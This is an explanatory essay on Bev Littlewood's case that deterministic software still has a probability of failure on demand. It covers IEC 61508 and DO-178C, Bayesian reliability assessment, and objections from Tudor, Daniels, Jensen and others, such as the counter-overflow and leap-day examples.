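# Bev Littlewood's argument that deterministic software still has a probability of failure

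## Why some engineers say software has no failure probability

Engineers who study software reliability use probabilities to describe how often programs fail in use, as other engineers do for pumps, valves and relays. Some of their colleagues think this is a mistake because programs are deterministic. Given the same input and the same internal state, a program produces the same result every time, so it either always fails under those conditions or never does. On this view, it is unclear what it could mean for a program to fail with a probability of one in a thousand.

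Bev Littlewood, emeritus professor of software engineering at City, University of London, has argued since the 1970s that it makes sense to say deterministic software has a probability of failure, because nobody knows in advance which inputs will arrive or which of them the program gets wrong. The disagreement matters in practice because somebody has to decide whether a computer may shut down a reactor or help to fly an airliner, and two of the best-known standards for safety-critical software treat failure probability quite differently.

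### A shutdown program with one wrong branch

In a hypothetical example, a program that protects a nuclear reactor reads the temperature and pressure. When the temperature passes a limit, the program must drop the control rods to stop the reaction. But the programmer has made one mistake, so if the pressure is in a certain narrow band, the code takes the wrong branch and leaves the rods where they are.

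The wrong branch is a *fault*, which is a defect in the program. A *failure* is an event in which the reactor overheats while the pressure is in the band, and the rods stay up. The program can contain the fault for decades without failing, as long as the reactor never overheats while the pressure is in the band. A *demand* is an occasion on which the reactor overheats and the program has to act, including everything the program receives on that occasion. The inputs that the program gets wrong make up its *failure set*.

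How much the fault matters depends on the *operational profile*, the probabilities with which different demands occur in a given plant. The *probability of failure on demand*, or pfd, is the chance that the program fails on a demand drawn at random from those that occur in use. If the pressure lies in the band on one overheating in 5,000, the pfd is 0.0002. At another plant, where this happens on one overheating in 20, the same program has a pfd of 0.05.

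Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the general form. (Peter Ladkin, of the University of Bielefeld, is Littlewood's co-author on this subject and sits on standards committees.) They take a program whose output depends on its input *d* and on nothing else, and define a function Corr(*d*) that equals 1 where the output is correct and 0 where it is incorrect. The inputs come from a set *D*, which includes any garbled data that faults elsewhere in the system might pass on, and they arrive according to a distribution, Distr. The pfd is then the total probability of the failure set:

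pfd = Σ Distr(*d*), summed over every *d* in *D* for which Corr(*d*) = 0.

This definition treats the software as deterministic, since Corr(*d*) has one fixed value for each input. The only source of chance is Distr. An engineer who denies that software has a failure probability could therefore accept the arithmetic and still object that the result describes only the plant and its demands, not the program. Much of the dispute is about whether that objection is sound.

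### Wear and design

The meaning of a failure probability seems clear for a relay or a valve. Contacts corrode and metal fatigues at different rates in different parts, so an engineer watching a thousand relays cannot predict which will fail next, but can estimate how many will fail in a year. Engineers call these *random hardware failures*. They call a failure *systematic* when it comes from a fault in the design. A systematic failure recurs whenever exactly the same circumstances return, and replacing the part with a new copy does not prevent it, because the copy has the same fault.

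The definitions in IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, follow this division (quoted in Morgan, 2018, *Systematic and random error in systems*). A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from some form of hardware degradation. A systematic failure has a deterministic relation to its cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or something similar can eliminate it.

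A reader who compares the two definitions may conclude that since random failures have a rate, systematic failures, which are deterministic, have none. Neither definition includes that claim, but some glossaries come closer to it. In the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry dictionary, the entry *Random Failure* states that random failures may have a predictable rate that permits probability calculations, and that they are "the contrary of systematic failures" from the probabilistic point of view.

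Members of the standards committee also had a practical reason for leaving systematic failures out of the calculations. According to *Random versus Systematic Failures*, by the consultancy exida, they thought that a change of design or procedure would permanently cure a systematic fault, leaving no further failures to count. This is reasonable for faults that engineers have found and completely fixed, but it doesn't justify ignoring the faults still in the system.

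Software seems to fail only systematically. Dewi Daniels and Nick Tudor, who both work for British software companies, point out in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022) that it has no corrosion, fatigue or fungus, and none of the variation in manufacture that mechanical engineers allow for with safety factors. They are among the few critics of Littlewood's position to have set out their case at length. They concede, though, that the distinction between random and systematic failure doesn't exactly match the one between hardware and software. Complex electronic chips can fail in very similar ways to programs, since engineers design them in a language that resembles a programming language. Morgan has a different worry about the definitions. A few stray photons may flip a bit in a computer's memory, which is clearly a random physical event but hardly degradation.

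### The view Littlewood opposes

Littlewood trained as a statistician and published his first paper on software reliability, with J. L. Verrall, in 1973. In 1983 he founded the Centre for Software Reliability at what was then City University London, and he directed it until 2003. From 1990 to 2005 he sat on the UK's Nuclear Safety Advisory Committee, where he took part in the controversy over the first software-based protection system for a British power reactor.

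In early 2015 his paper with Ladkin set off a long quarrel on a mailing list for system-safety engineers. Littlewood joined in late, with a message that Jensen (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, reproduced when replying to it. Some of the postings, Littlewood wrote, took him back forty years. He listed the opinions he had in mind:

- "There's no such thing as software reliability."
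- Probability is the wrong tool, because a program is deterministic or, in another version, because it fails systematically.
- "Software does not fail."

The last of these opinions is the most extreme, and it is probably a dispute about the word "fail". If failing means breaking, as a relay breaks, then a program that does exactly what its code prescribes has not failed, however bad the consequences. Under the definition given above, it is a failure if the rods stay up while the reactor overheats, whatever the code prescribes. The opinion about determinism is the serious one. People who hold it can accept that programs go wrong in use, and that some do so more often than others, but still deny that probability is the right way to describe this.

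Littlewood wrote these summaries as an opponent, in some exasperation, and he wondered whether another item on his list was an unfair caricature. But Daniels and Tudor later published something close to the second opinion. They write that mechanical engineers sometimes ask for a reliability figure for the software in a system, and tend not to be satisfied by the reply that it is either a 1 or a 0. This is understandable, because if the scale separates faultless programs from faulty ones, the shutdown program with its one wrong branch scores 0, and so does a program that never shuts the reactor down at all. Daniels and Tudor add that many practising engineers distrust failure rates for software, although no academic paper had challenged those rates. The view would then be found mostly in workshops, committees and mailing lists, which may be why Littlewood has had to answer it so often.

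A more modest position is that software may well have a failure probability, but nobody can work it out reliably enough to use. This is easy to confuse with the claim that software has no failure probability, and the difference matters when reading the standards.

### Software in IEC 61508

Engineers apply IEC 61508 in fields from chemical plants to railway signalling. They give each safety function, such as "stop the reaction when the reactor overheats", a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, each with a numerical target. For a function that acts only on demand, SIL 1 means a pfd between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Each further level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 means a pfd between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. If nothing but the software could go wrong, the invented shutdown function would fall within SIL 3 at the first plant and SIL 1 at the second.

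Software takes on the safety integrity level (SIL) of the function it serves, but the developer does not have to show that it meets the corresponding numerical target. Ladkin and Littlewood call this an apparent oddity of the standard, which lists recommended development methods instead of requiring a demonstration of reliability. Ladkin (2015) explains in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* that the numerical requirements apply to the whole safety function, including hardware, and cover only random failures, whereas software failures count as systematic. According to Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, the omission is deliberate and extends to design errors in hardware. Instead of a probability, a component has a "systematic capability", a non-numerical grade of how suitable it is for a function at a given SIL.

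The official reasoning is in one sentence of the introduction to Part 4 of the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). The probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but a manufacturer may still claim that a safety function has met its numerical target if it has met all the requirements of the standard. A claim of SIL 3 for a computer-based function therefore rests partly on calculations of hardware wear and partly on the software's compliance with the standard.

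The definitions in the same part are hard to reconcile with this. IEC defines safety integrity as the probability that a system performs its safety functions satisfactorily, and software safety integrity as the part of safety integrity that relates to dangerous systematic failures attributable to software. Software safety integrity is therefore part of a probability, yet the introduction describes it as generally impossible to quantify.

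Part 7 of IEC 61508 surveys techniques, and its Annex D gives a statistical method for deriving a numerical claim about existing software from its record in use. A table links each SIL to a number of demands or hours without failure. The annex is informative, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. Daniels and Tudor note that Part 3, on software, also recommends probabilistic testing, and highly recommends it for validation at SIL 4. Engineers who believe that systematic failures have no probability and engineers who want to calculate that probability can therefore both find support in IEC 61508.

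Littlewood called Annex D messy and incoherent, and he and Ladkin wrote a paper to try to clean it up. Ladkin objects in particular to Annex D recommending the method for operating systems. An operating system's record consists of long sequences of inputs, from start-up to shut-down, and each sequence has probably occurred only once. But the calculation holds only if future use has the same distribution of inputs as past use. Developers are less cautious, and Ladkin and Littlewood say it is common for a client to bring an assessor an operating system's logs, showing about 100 million hours without failure, and expect SIL 3 on that basis.

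The second edition, from 2010, is still in force in December 2026. Voting on the third edition of Part 7 closed on 13 November 2026, and its main changes include a revised Annex D with new wording, explanations and examples (IEC, 2026). The new edition as a whole is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. The basic position seems likely to stay, because the committee draft of the new Part 4, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps the sentence about systematic failures almost word for word. The committee could still change it.

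### Software in DO-178C

DO-178C, published in 2011 by the American standards body RTCA, is the corresponding standard in civil aviation. It also defines software levels, but does not assign failure probabilities to them. Spriggs (2015) observes in *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)* that the standard's requirements for how developers work depend on how severe the consequences of a failure would be, not on how probable the failure is.

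Daniels and Tudor quote RTCA's statement that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software", so safety assessors cannot use rates based on those levels as they would use hardware failure rates. RTCA also declined to give guidance on models that predict reliability from features of the development process, such as the structure of the code or the rate at which defects turn up. RTCA said the methods available at the time did not yield results that deserved confidence.

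The complaint in these passages is about methods for calculating software's failure probability, not about whether it has one. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) seems to have taken the same position. In a message that Spriggs quotes, Mike Ellims recalls a meeting with the heads of an FAA certification panel, who did not consider software failure rates because the agency did not believe that anyone could calculate them reliably. The aviation industry relies instead on design assurance, a set of prescribed activities for finding and removing design errors during development. *Introduction to DO-178C*, by Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools for aviation software, says the industry does this because there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors.

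Littlewood found this unsatisfactory. He was working from quotations of DO-178C and its predecessor DO-178B, which said the methods did not deserve confidence "at the level required for this purpose". He wrote that this could be taken to mean that the industry can measure the failure rate, but knows the result would fall far short of the extreme figures aviation needs, and has therefore decided not to measure it. He was uncomfortable with that, though he also called the industry's safety record hugely impressive.

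DO-178C was still in use in February 2025, when Grazebrook, at Airbus, advised engineers to consider it together with ARP4754B, the standard for the whole aircraft system (*Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, 2025). Manufacturers are pressing for a different kind of evidence. Daniels and Tudor report that RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have directed a joint committee to write guidance on using commercial and open-source software in aircraft, and on service history, the record of how a product has performed in use. Annex D also starts from this kind of record.

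## Littlewood's argument and how he has stated it

Littlewood agrees with his opponents that software fails systematically, but thinks they have misunderstood what the word describes. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) calls the distinction between random and systematic failures very misleading because the names suggest that engineers need probability only for random failures. Littlewood separates the *fault mechanism*, or how a fault produces a failure, from the *failure process*, the series of failures people see when the system is in use. "Systematic" describes the mechanism and does not specify when failures will happen.

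His argument has six steps:

1. If a program fails on an input, it will fail on that input every time until somebody removes the fault.
2. In use, the program therefore fails when an input from its failure set arrives, and at no other time.
3. Nobody can say with certainty which inputs will arrive.
4. Nobody knows exactly which inputs are in the failure set.
5. So nobody can predict with certainty when the program will next fail.
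6. Probability is the right way to describe this uncertainty, so measures such as the pfd make sense for software as well as hardware.

Littlewood's argument starts from the determinism that his opponents cite against him. Someone can accept the first five steps and still question the last, as Jensen did in 2015, doubting that probability was the only candidate.

The third and fourth steps come from Littlewood's earlier essay, *Evaluation of Software Dependability* (1996), where he gives two main sources of uncertainty about when a program will fail: people do not know which inputs it gets wrong or which inputs its environment will present.

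### What counts as an input

A program always does the same thing with the same input only if "input" covers everything that affects the result. Littlewood and his City colleague Lorenzo Strigini define it that way in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (1997), which they wrote for the European Space Agency. For a program that reads its data once, runs and stops, the input may be a short list of values. If a control program reads two sensors 100 times in one run, its input is a sequence of 200 numbers. The timing of the readings can matter too, as can anything that other programs have left in the computer's memory.

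Engineers don't always know what affects a program. Ladkin and Littlewood report a case in which a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals at all. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped operating as intended. Anyone who had left GPS off the list of inputs would have seen the program succeed and then fail on what looked like the same input.

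Littlewood deals with such cases in a footnote to the 2000 paper. Software failures are often difficult to reproduce, he writes, because they depend on conditions that are hard to observe, such as what other programs on the same computer are doing. Some design faults in hardware merely make a system very vulnerable to stress, for example from corrosion or electromagnetic interference. He thinks this strengthens the case for probability. The difficulty of reproducing failures is compatible with determinism if the hidden conditions count as part of the input. But determinism then helps little in predicting failures, since an engineer cannot exactly repeat circumstances that nobody has observed.

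### One program in two environments

Ladkin and Littlewood's formula for the pfd is easier to work with in a shorter notation. Let Q(*x*) be the probability of the input *x* in the operational profile, and let v(*x*) be 1 if the program fails on *x* and 0 if it does not. Then

pfd = Σ Q(*x*)v(*x*), summed over every possible input *x*.

Suppose there are a million possible inputs, all equally likely, and the program fails on 20 of them. Each input has a probability of 0.000001, so the pfd is 20 × 0.000001 = 0.00002, or one in 50,000. Now suppose a customer installs the program where each of those 20 inputs is 50 times as likely. The pfd there is 20 × 0.00005 = 0.001, or one in 1,000, although the program has not changed.

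The difference is easier to see over many demands. If the demands are independent and the pfd stays the same, they form a Bernoulli process, and the chance of *n* demands without a failure is (1 − pfd)ⁿ. Over 1,000 demands, the original user has about a 98% chance of seeing no failures, while the new customer has about a 37% chance.

A single input can cause such a difference. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of software with a maintenance mode, switched on by a certain combination of inputs, in which it shows its internal data to an engineer and routinely fails to do its critical job. The records of past use that a customer receives will usually not include this combination, and the customer may not know it exists. If the customer's own equipment occasionally produces it, the software will occasionally fail, even if everything else about the new environment matches the old records.

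Littlewood has long accepted that a program's probability of failure depends on the environment in which it is used. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, write that "the reliability of a software product" is a loose way of referring to its reliability in a particular environment. In 1996 Littlewood added that the reliability of hardware also depends on how people use it.

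This helps answer the objection that a pfd describes only the plant and its demands. The pfd depends on v, a property of the program, as well as Q, a property of the environment. If a developer corrects the program's behaviour on 10 of the 20 failing inputs and breaks nothing else, the pfd halves in both environments, although neither environment has changed.

### An assessor who does not know the pfd

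These calculations assume that somebody knows both Q and v. In practice an assessor usually knows neither completely, and so is uncertain about the pfd itself.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, use a coin to explain how uncertainty about a program's probability of failure on demand (pfd) differs from uncertainty about its next failure. (John Rushby is a computer scientist at SRI International, a research institute in California.) Somebody who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss. This uncertainty about what will happen in the world is *aleatory*, and no amount of evidence removes it. Real coins may be biased, so the probability of heads may also be uncertain. This uncertainty is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge, and a long series of tosses will reduce it. For a program, uncertainty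 about whether the next demand will cause a failure is aleatory, and uncertainty about the true pfd is epistemic.

The two can be combined in one number. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long people use it, or that it has a pfd of 0.001. The assessor's probability that the next demand will fail is

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005.

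This is the average of the possible pfds, weighted by how strongly the assessor believes in each. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues, 2011) gives the general form. If a density f(*p*) describes the assessor's beliefs about the pfd, the probability of failure on a randomly selected demand is ∫₀¹ *p* f(*p*) d*p*.

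Now suppose that the program handles 1,000 demands without failing. A perfect program was certain to do this, but a program with a pfd of 0.001 had only a 37% chance of it. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the program is the faulty one falls from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.37) / (0.5 × 0.37 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.27.

The probability that the next demand will fail is therefore about 0.27 × 0.001 = 0.00027, a little over half of what it was. It fell because the assessor knows more. The program and its environment are the same as before, and the true pfd was either 0 or 0.001 all along.

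The assessor's ignorance also makes the outcomes of different demands dependent. For somebody who knows that the pfd is 0.001, a failure on one demand does not change the probability of failure on the next. But a failure on the first demand would show the assessor that the program is not perfect, and the assessor's probability of failure on the second would double from 0.0005 to 0.001. Successes also make further successes more likely. At the start, the assessor should put the probability of 1,000 successes in a row at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.37, or about 68%. An assessor who treated 0.0005 as the known pfd and multiplied as before would get 61%. Littlewood and Rushby say that this kind of independence is *conditional*, meaning that it holds once the value of the unknown parameter is given but generally not for somebody who is uncertain about that value.

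### The effect of fixing a fault

The argument so far applies to a program that doesn't change. Much of Littlewood's early work was about programs that developers repair as they find faults, and these repairs add another kind of uncertainty.

The earliest example is the model by Littlewood and Verrall (1973), in *A Bayesian Reliability Growth Model for Computer Software*. It applies to a program complete enough to run for a while between failures, and includes a rule for the effect of the programmer's repairs. The model uses only the lengths of time the program runs between failures, not its internal structure. This prediction method treated software failures probabilistically 23 years before the 1996 essay.

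The reasons are clearer in Littlewood and Sofer, in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, a report from the early 1980s that became a journal article in 1987. With Ariela Sofer of George Washington University, Littlewood examined one of the oldest models in the field. It assumes that a program starts with N faults and that every fix lowers the failure rate by the same amount, φ. Before the *i*th failure, the rate is then

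λᵢ = (N − *i* + 1)φ,

and the time until that failure is random, with an exponential distribution. Littlewood and Sofer thought the exponential distribution a plausible way to represent uncertainty about the stream of inputs. They found the equal reductions less plausible, because even after a successful fix nobody knows whether the programmer has removed a large fault or a small one.

The old model could give badly wrong results with the usual method of estimating N and φ. On one set of real failure data, after the 25th failure and every later one, it implied that no faults remained, but each time the program failed again. Littlewood and Sofer replaced the estimates with probability distributions for the unknown quantities and got better predictions on all the data sets they tried. They kept the assumption of equal reductions despite their doubts about it.

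In 1997 Littlewood and Strigini defined the *size* of a fault as the probability that a demand presents one of the failing inputs that a fix removes, and so the amount by which a successful fix reduces the pfd. On this view a fault is well defined only once somebody has fixed it. One programmer may need several fixes to correct what a better programmer corrects with one, so they would report different numbers of faults in the same program. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that engineers cannot properly say how many faults a program contains, only that it is faulty. This is a difficulty for any model that starts by counting faults.

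Faults can differ enormously in size. The 2000 paper reproduces data that E. N. Adams published in 1984 on faults in large IBM systems. About a third of the faults were in the rarest class, and each of these would appear about once in 5,000 years of running. About 1% or fewer were in the most frequent class, and each of these would appear about once every 19 months. Fixing one of the rarest faults barely improves the program and may make it worse, because attempted fixes commonly introduce new faults, as Littlewood noted in 1996.

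Large faults also tend to cause failures first, so later fixes usually improve reliability less. Littlewood gives figures for a command and control system whose developers fixed it as it failed. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total running time on test grew almost twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 seconds, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 seconds.

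### The statements from 1996 to 2015

By 1996 Littlewood was tracing the uncertainty to people. He wrote that software is pure design, so its failures always come from mistakes people make when solving difficult and novel problems. His opponents tended to look for certainty in the finished code, but he was interested in what its designers had failed to notice. This is probably why his 1996 essay lists not knowing which inputs cause failures first, as a separate source of uncertainty.

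Littlewood and Strigini had already distinguished the fault mechanism from the failure process in 1997, in almost the same words as the 2000 paper. They also described the operational profile as a probability distribution over all possible inputs, which supplies the main parts of the pfd formula. In *Software Reliability and Dependability*, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) repeated the distinction for a conference of software engineers. They added that if engineers knew which untried inputs would cause failures, they could use that information to fix the program.

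In 2011 Bishop and colleagues wrote as if the argument was over. They recalled how hard it had been, 30 years earlier, to persuade some software experts that probability was appropriate, and said that people now widely agreed on what "systematic failure" meant. They were mainly interested in epistemic uncertainty, by which they meant doubt about whether a claimed probability of failure on demand is true, and they thought software engineers had neglected it. They classed not knowing which inputs will cause failure, or when those inputs will arrive, as aleatory uncertainty.

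Four years later Littlewood made the old argument again. In his message to the mailing list, which Jensen reproduced, he quoted a passage that he said he had first used thirty years earlier and had only slightly modified. That would date the passage to about 1985, but he did not say where it had appeared. According to the passage, the "main source of uncertainty" is the software's interaction with the outside world, and in particular when it will receive an input that makes it fail. In a later message in the thread that Jensen had joined, Littlewood shortened the argument further, saying that software encounters faults randomly, so it fails randomly.

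The emphasis differs between the texts. In 1996 ignorance of the failing inputs was one of two main sources of uncertainty, in 2011 it was part of aleatory uncertainty, and in 2015 future inputs were the main source. These differences don't necessarily show that Littlewood changed his mind, because the 2015 passage may date from about 1985, which would make its emphasis on future inputs older than the 1996 essay. He may have kept several versions of the argument for different readers.

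### Whether the argument needs both sources

The failure set of the shutdown program with one wrong branch is known exactly, but its pfd at the first plant is still 0.0002. An engineer who has read the faulty line of code can't say whether the next overheating will make the program fail. Uncertainty about future inputs is enough to give this program a failure probability.

In the reverse case, a program will process one fixed file whose contents are fully known in advance, but nobody knows whether the program handles it correctly. An assessor might reasonably put the chance of failure at 10%. But if the operators ran the same file a thousand times under identical conditions, they would get a thousand failures or none. The 10% describes the assessor's ignorance, not how often the program would fail in use.

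So the reply to the objection from determinism needs only the uncertainty about inputs, which the 2015 version rightly emphasizes. Ignorance of the failing inputs still matters, because it is one reason assessors have to estimate a pfd instead of calculating it from the formula. It also means that a failure can surprise an operator who sees the input coming. An operator who knew the failure set could tell from each demand whether the program would fail.

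The 2011 classification is harder to defend. Littlewood and Rushby call aleatory uncertainty irreducible, but testing can reduce ignorance about which inputs fail, so that ignorance looks epistemic by their standard. Bishop and colleagues could answer that they were describing a single event, failure on a randomly selected demand, whose probability is the same whether or not anyone can list the failing inputs. The label does not affect the worked examples above.

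Under the formula, the pfd is exactly 0 if the program correctly handles every input that can occur, and exactly 1 if it fails on every input that can occur. A program without faults has a pfd of 0, but so does a faulty program in an environment where the failing inputs never arrive. If only one input can occur, the pfd must be either 0 or 1, and a participant in the thread with Jensen observed that the program's behaviour would then be entirely predictable. Daniels and Tudor's reply that a program's reliability is either a 1 or a 0 is correct in these cases, but wrong for a program that receives many different inputs and fails on some of them.

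In a footnote to the 1996 essay, Littlewood says he might believe that a system has a failure rate of zero and yet reject a claim that it fails less than once in a billion hours, even though zero is the stronger claim. Somebody who claims zero is arguing by logic that the system is simple enough to contain no design faults, whereas somebody who claims the billion-hour figure admits that there may be faults and has to show that their effect is, in Littlewood's words, "literally, incredibly small".

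## The objections and the replies

Littlewood's critics mostly accept that software receives unpredictable inputs. Some deny that the software therefore has a reliability, and others doubt that the usual statistical models fit real programs. Engineers argued about the word "reliability" on the mailing list in March 2015, and about the models in a new British journal in 2022.

### Random inputs and a fixed program

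On 9 March 2015, in the thread with Jensen, Nick Tudor objected to Littlewood's statement that the execution of software is a random process. Littlewood had said that a program always fails when the same circumstances return, so Tudor concluded that it either works in its context of use or it doesn't. He thought failures that look random only confirm that "the world is a messy place". In another message, Tudor added that the same inputs always produce the same output, and that the environment is random rather than the software.

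Littlewood answered that this was his point, since random inputs make the failures random too, and asked whether Tudor would withdraw the objection. Tudor refused, agreeing that the environment was almost certainly random but arguing that the software had no "reliability" because it was not random itself. Littlewood then suggested speaking of the reliability of a (software, environment) pair, which he admitted was clumsy. Tudor thought about it overnight and sided with Michael Holloway of NASA.

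Holloway wanted to keep the word "reliability" for failures caused by physical degradation over time. Littlewood accepted that design faults are different, since people may want to remove them, but found the restriction too narrow because a driver whose car has broken down would not be comforted to hear that it was perfectly reliable and merely had design faults. Alvery Grazebrook of Airbus had seen manufacturers use such definitions to avoid design standards. Some put a system's behaviour into data tables and claimed that only the program reading the tables was software. Littlewood agreed that this was a danger, having seen a critical system whose software was hugely controversial while hardly anyone worried about its massive configuration data.

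Mathematically, the dispute is mostly about words. Tudor's random inputs and fixed outputs are the Q and v of the pfd formula. Ladkin had described a similar calculation to him, which draws many long sequences of inputs, notes where the first wrong output falls in each, and averages those positions. Tudor said that the mathematics might be right but that Littlewood's side was applying it incorrectly. Ladkin asked him for a proof or a counterexample, and by Ladkin's account Tudor declined.

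Tudor also had a practical complaint, that talk of software reliability cost industry and taxpayers money and was holding back the British nuclear sector. He wanted the subject removed from IEC 61508, or at least a disclaimer letting developers propose other ways to show that software is acceptably safe. New vocabulary would not settle this complaint, because a regulator would still have to decide whether to ask for a probability of failure, whatever it was called. Littlewood thought the charge of excessive cost needed to be backed by an analysis of the risks as serious as the one behind the nuclear requirements, and Tudor had not offered one.

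### Uncertainty in combat

Jensen, who has worked on military systems for decades, objected to Littlewood's claim that probability is the only candidate for treating uncertainty quantitatively. He wrote that combat specialists agree that few of the uncertainties in combat, including the software failures it causes, are realistically random. These failures are irregular, chaotic and interdependent, and they arise in competition with an enemy. He thought engineers could reason about them better with methods more expressive than classical probability.

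Littlewood conceded that the simple models did not look suitable for combat. These were the Bernoulli process and its continuous-time counterpart, the Poisson process, in which failures occur independently at a constant average rate. But an assessor has to model only the failures, which may follow a simpler pattern than the events that lead to them. In his early work, Littlewood had modelled a program as a set of fallible sub-programs that pass control to one another. The exact pattern of failures in this model is complicated, but it is close to a Poisson process if the sub-programs pass control much more often than they fail. Littlewood did not claim that this applied to Jensen's systems, although Jensen replied that he had done much the same thing with useful results.

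Littlewood and Jensen also discussed alternatives to standard probability. Jensen uses imprecise probabilities, which give a range instead of a single value; Dempster–Shafer theory, which can give weight to a group of possibilities without dividing that weight among them; and fuzzy methods, which allow degrees of membership in a category. Littlewood said the results are hard to fit into a safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe, because the other figures in it are normally probabilities. He also found it hard to understand what the numbers mean. Jensen wondered about that too, but said he often used these methods successfully.

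Littlewood's answer gives good reasons for preferring probability in a safety case, but it does not support his claim that probability is the only candidate, because he was comparing probability with other candidates.

Littlewood and Jensen also disagreed about the word "stochastic". Littlewood said it just means "uncertain in time", while Jensen thought chaotic behaviour could be uncertain in time without being stochastic. Littlewood's definition seems too loose for his own purposes, because estimating a probability of failure on demand from past use also requires inputs that arrive with fairly stable frequencies. Chaos alone need not prevent this, since a coin obeys deterministic mechanics and still lands heads about half the time. An enemy is a harder case, because one who finds an input that defeats a program will send it again. Both men favoured Bayesian probability, which can express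 a belief about what the enemy will do, but that belief would rest more on judgement than on counts of past failures.

### The counter that overflows

Daniels and Tudor published a more technical objection in January 2022. A Bernoulli process requires the same probability of success on every run, and Salako and Zhao (2022) confirm that statistical models of software often assume this. Daniels and Tudor think the assumption is usually unwarranted, partly because most programs keep some information, or *state*, from one run to the next.

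Their example is a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter each time it runs. The counter cannot hold a number larger than 65,535, which it reaches after 65,535 correct runs. On the next run the counter goes back to zero, and the program produces a wrong output. The probability of success is therefore 1 on each of the first 65,535 runs and 0 on the 65,536th.

Just before the failure, the program's record looks excellent. Annex D of IEC 61508 requires 46,000 demands without failure for SIL 3 at 99% confidence, because a program with a pfd of 0.0001 would have only about a 1% chance of completing that many without failing. An assessor who took the figure straight from the table would accept this program, even if its next run was certain to fail.

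Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that Daniels and Tudor never defined a trial. A trial needs a given starting state, an input that triggers the program, and an outcome of either success or failure. In their example the starting state changes with every run, so the outcome depends on how many runs came before. Ladkin agrees that this is not a Bernoulli process, but says developers know how to avoid the problem by clearing a program's memory before each run.

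Ladkin describes a simplified device for shutting down a reactor. If an input line stays high for a set time, the device must send a shutdown command. It then resets all its memory to zero. Each such signal starts a new trial. The device might also send a command when there has been no signal, but that could happen at any moment, so he would model it separately, in continuous time.

Ladkin and Littlewood had already set out most of the conditions in 2015. To treat a record of use as a Bernoulli process and predict future failures from it, an assessor has to show that:

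- every trial starts from the same defined state, or that the record leaves out any that did not;
- the outcome of a trial does not depend on earlier trials;
- the probability of failure stays constant;
- future inputs will have the same distribution as the recorded ones;
- the record includes every failure, even one that another failure masked, and no false alarms;
- no unnoticed feature of the environment affects the result.

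These conditions still allow some programs with memory. For example, a program that checks whether a temperature is rising too fast must store earlier readings. Ladkin and Littlewood divide it into a part that calculates the rise and a part that acts when the rise is too fast. The second part needs no memory, so the Bernoulli model can apply to it. If a program restarts at intervals, they treat everything it receives between two restarts as one long input.

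Treating the inputs this way also works for the counter, but it can make trials very long. Suppose the operators restart the program every week. If it runs 1,000 times a week, the counter never gets past 1,000 and the fault never appears. If it runs 100,000 times a week, every week-long trial fails, including the first. If nobody ever restarts it, its whole working life is a single trial, and 65,535 correct runs are only the beginning.

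Ladkin's reply therefore works only if the program resets in service, and even a restart may not be enough. Ladkin and Littlewood mention that the Linux kernel leaves part of its memory uncleared when it starts, because its random-number generator needs the leftover contents.

The counter is a problem for the Bernoulli model, but not for the idea that software has a failure probability. If the program recovers after each wrong output, it fails once in every 65,536 runs, and somebody who doesn't know the current count can reasonably use that as the probability that the next run will fail. But the failures are evenly spaced, so the program cannot complete 65,536 runs in a row without failing, whereas a Bernoulli process with the same failure probability would have a 37% chance of doing so.

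Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *Letter to the Editor*, separate three matters that they think Daniels and Tudor mix together: misuse of a model, validity of a model and adequacy of the evidence. The counter concerns validity. Littlewood and Strigini accept that the Bernoulli model does not always fit, but defend it for reactor protection systems. The previous demand may have been a year ago, so its outcome is unlikely to affect the next one, and there are good arguments that the pfd stays roughly constant for some time. They add that more general models have an extensive literature, and that their own 1997 guidelines explained how to deal with state. Daniels and Tudor accept that the model may suit a simple software interlock with no state.

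Derek Jones, who writes a blog on evidence-based software engineering, sided with Daniels and Tudor. In *Two Preprints* (2022), he argued that the Bernoulli model suits only coin tosses and very simple systems, because a real program contains many mistakes with different probabilities of causing a failure. Jones seems to confuse the number of mistakes a demand triggers with whether the program fails. Suppose three mistakes affect different inputs and cause failures on 1, 2 and 7 demands in 10,000. The program then fails on 10 demands in 10,000. If the demands are independent and their probabilities don't change, the program's successes and failures form a Bernoulli process with a pfd of 0.001.

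### The missing 29 February

Daniels and Tudor also imagine a program that handles 29 February incorrectly. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it will have run for 4 × 365 × 24 = 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and it will fail the next day. They say its users would have had a high degree of confidence in it.

Ladkin asks what model could have given them that confidence. This program takes the date as an input, and dates do not repeat, so the record contains none of the dates on which the program will run in future. Its past behaviour therefore supports no useful conclusion about later dates. Engineers usually try to separate the code that depends on the date and analyse it without running it, though Ladkin admits this may not work.

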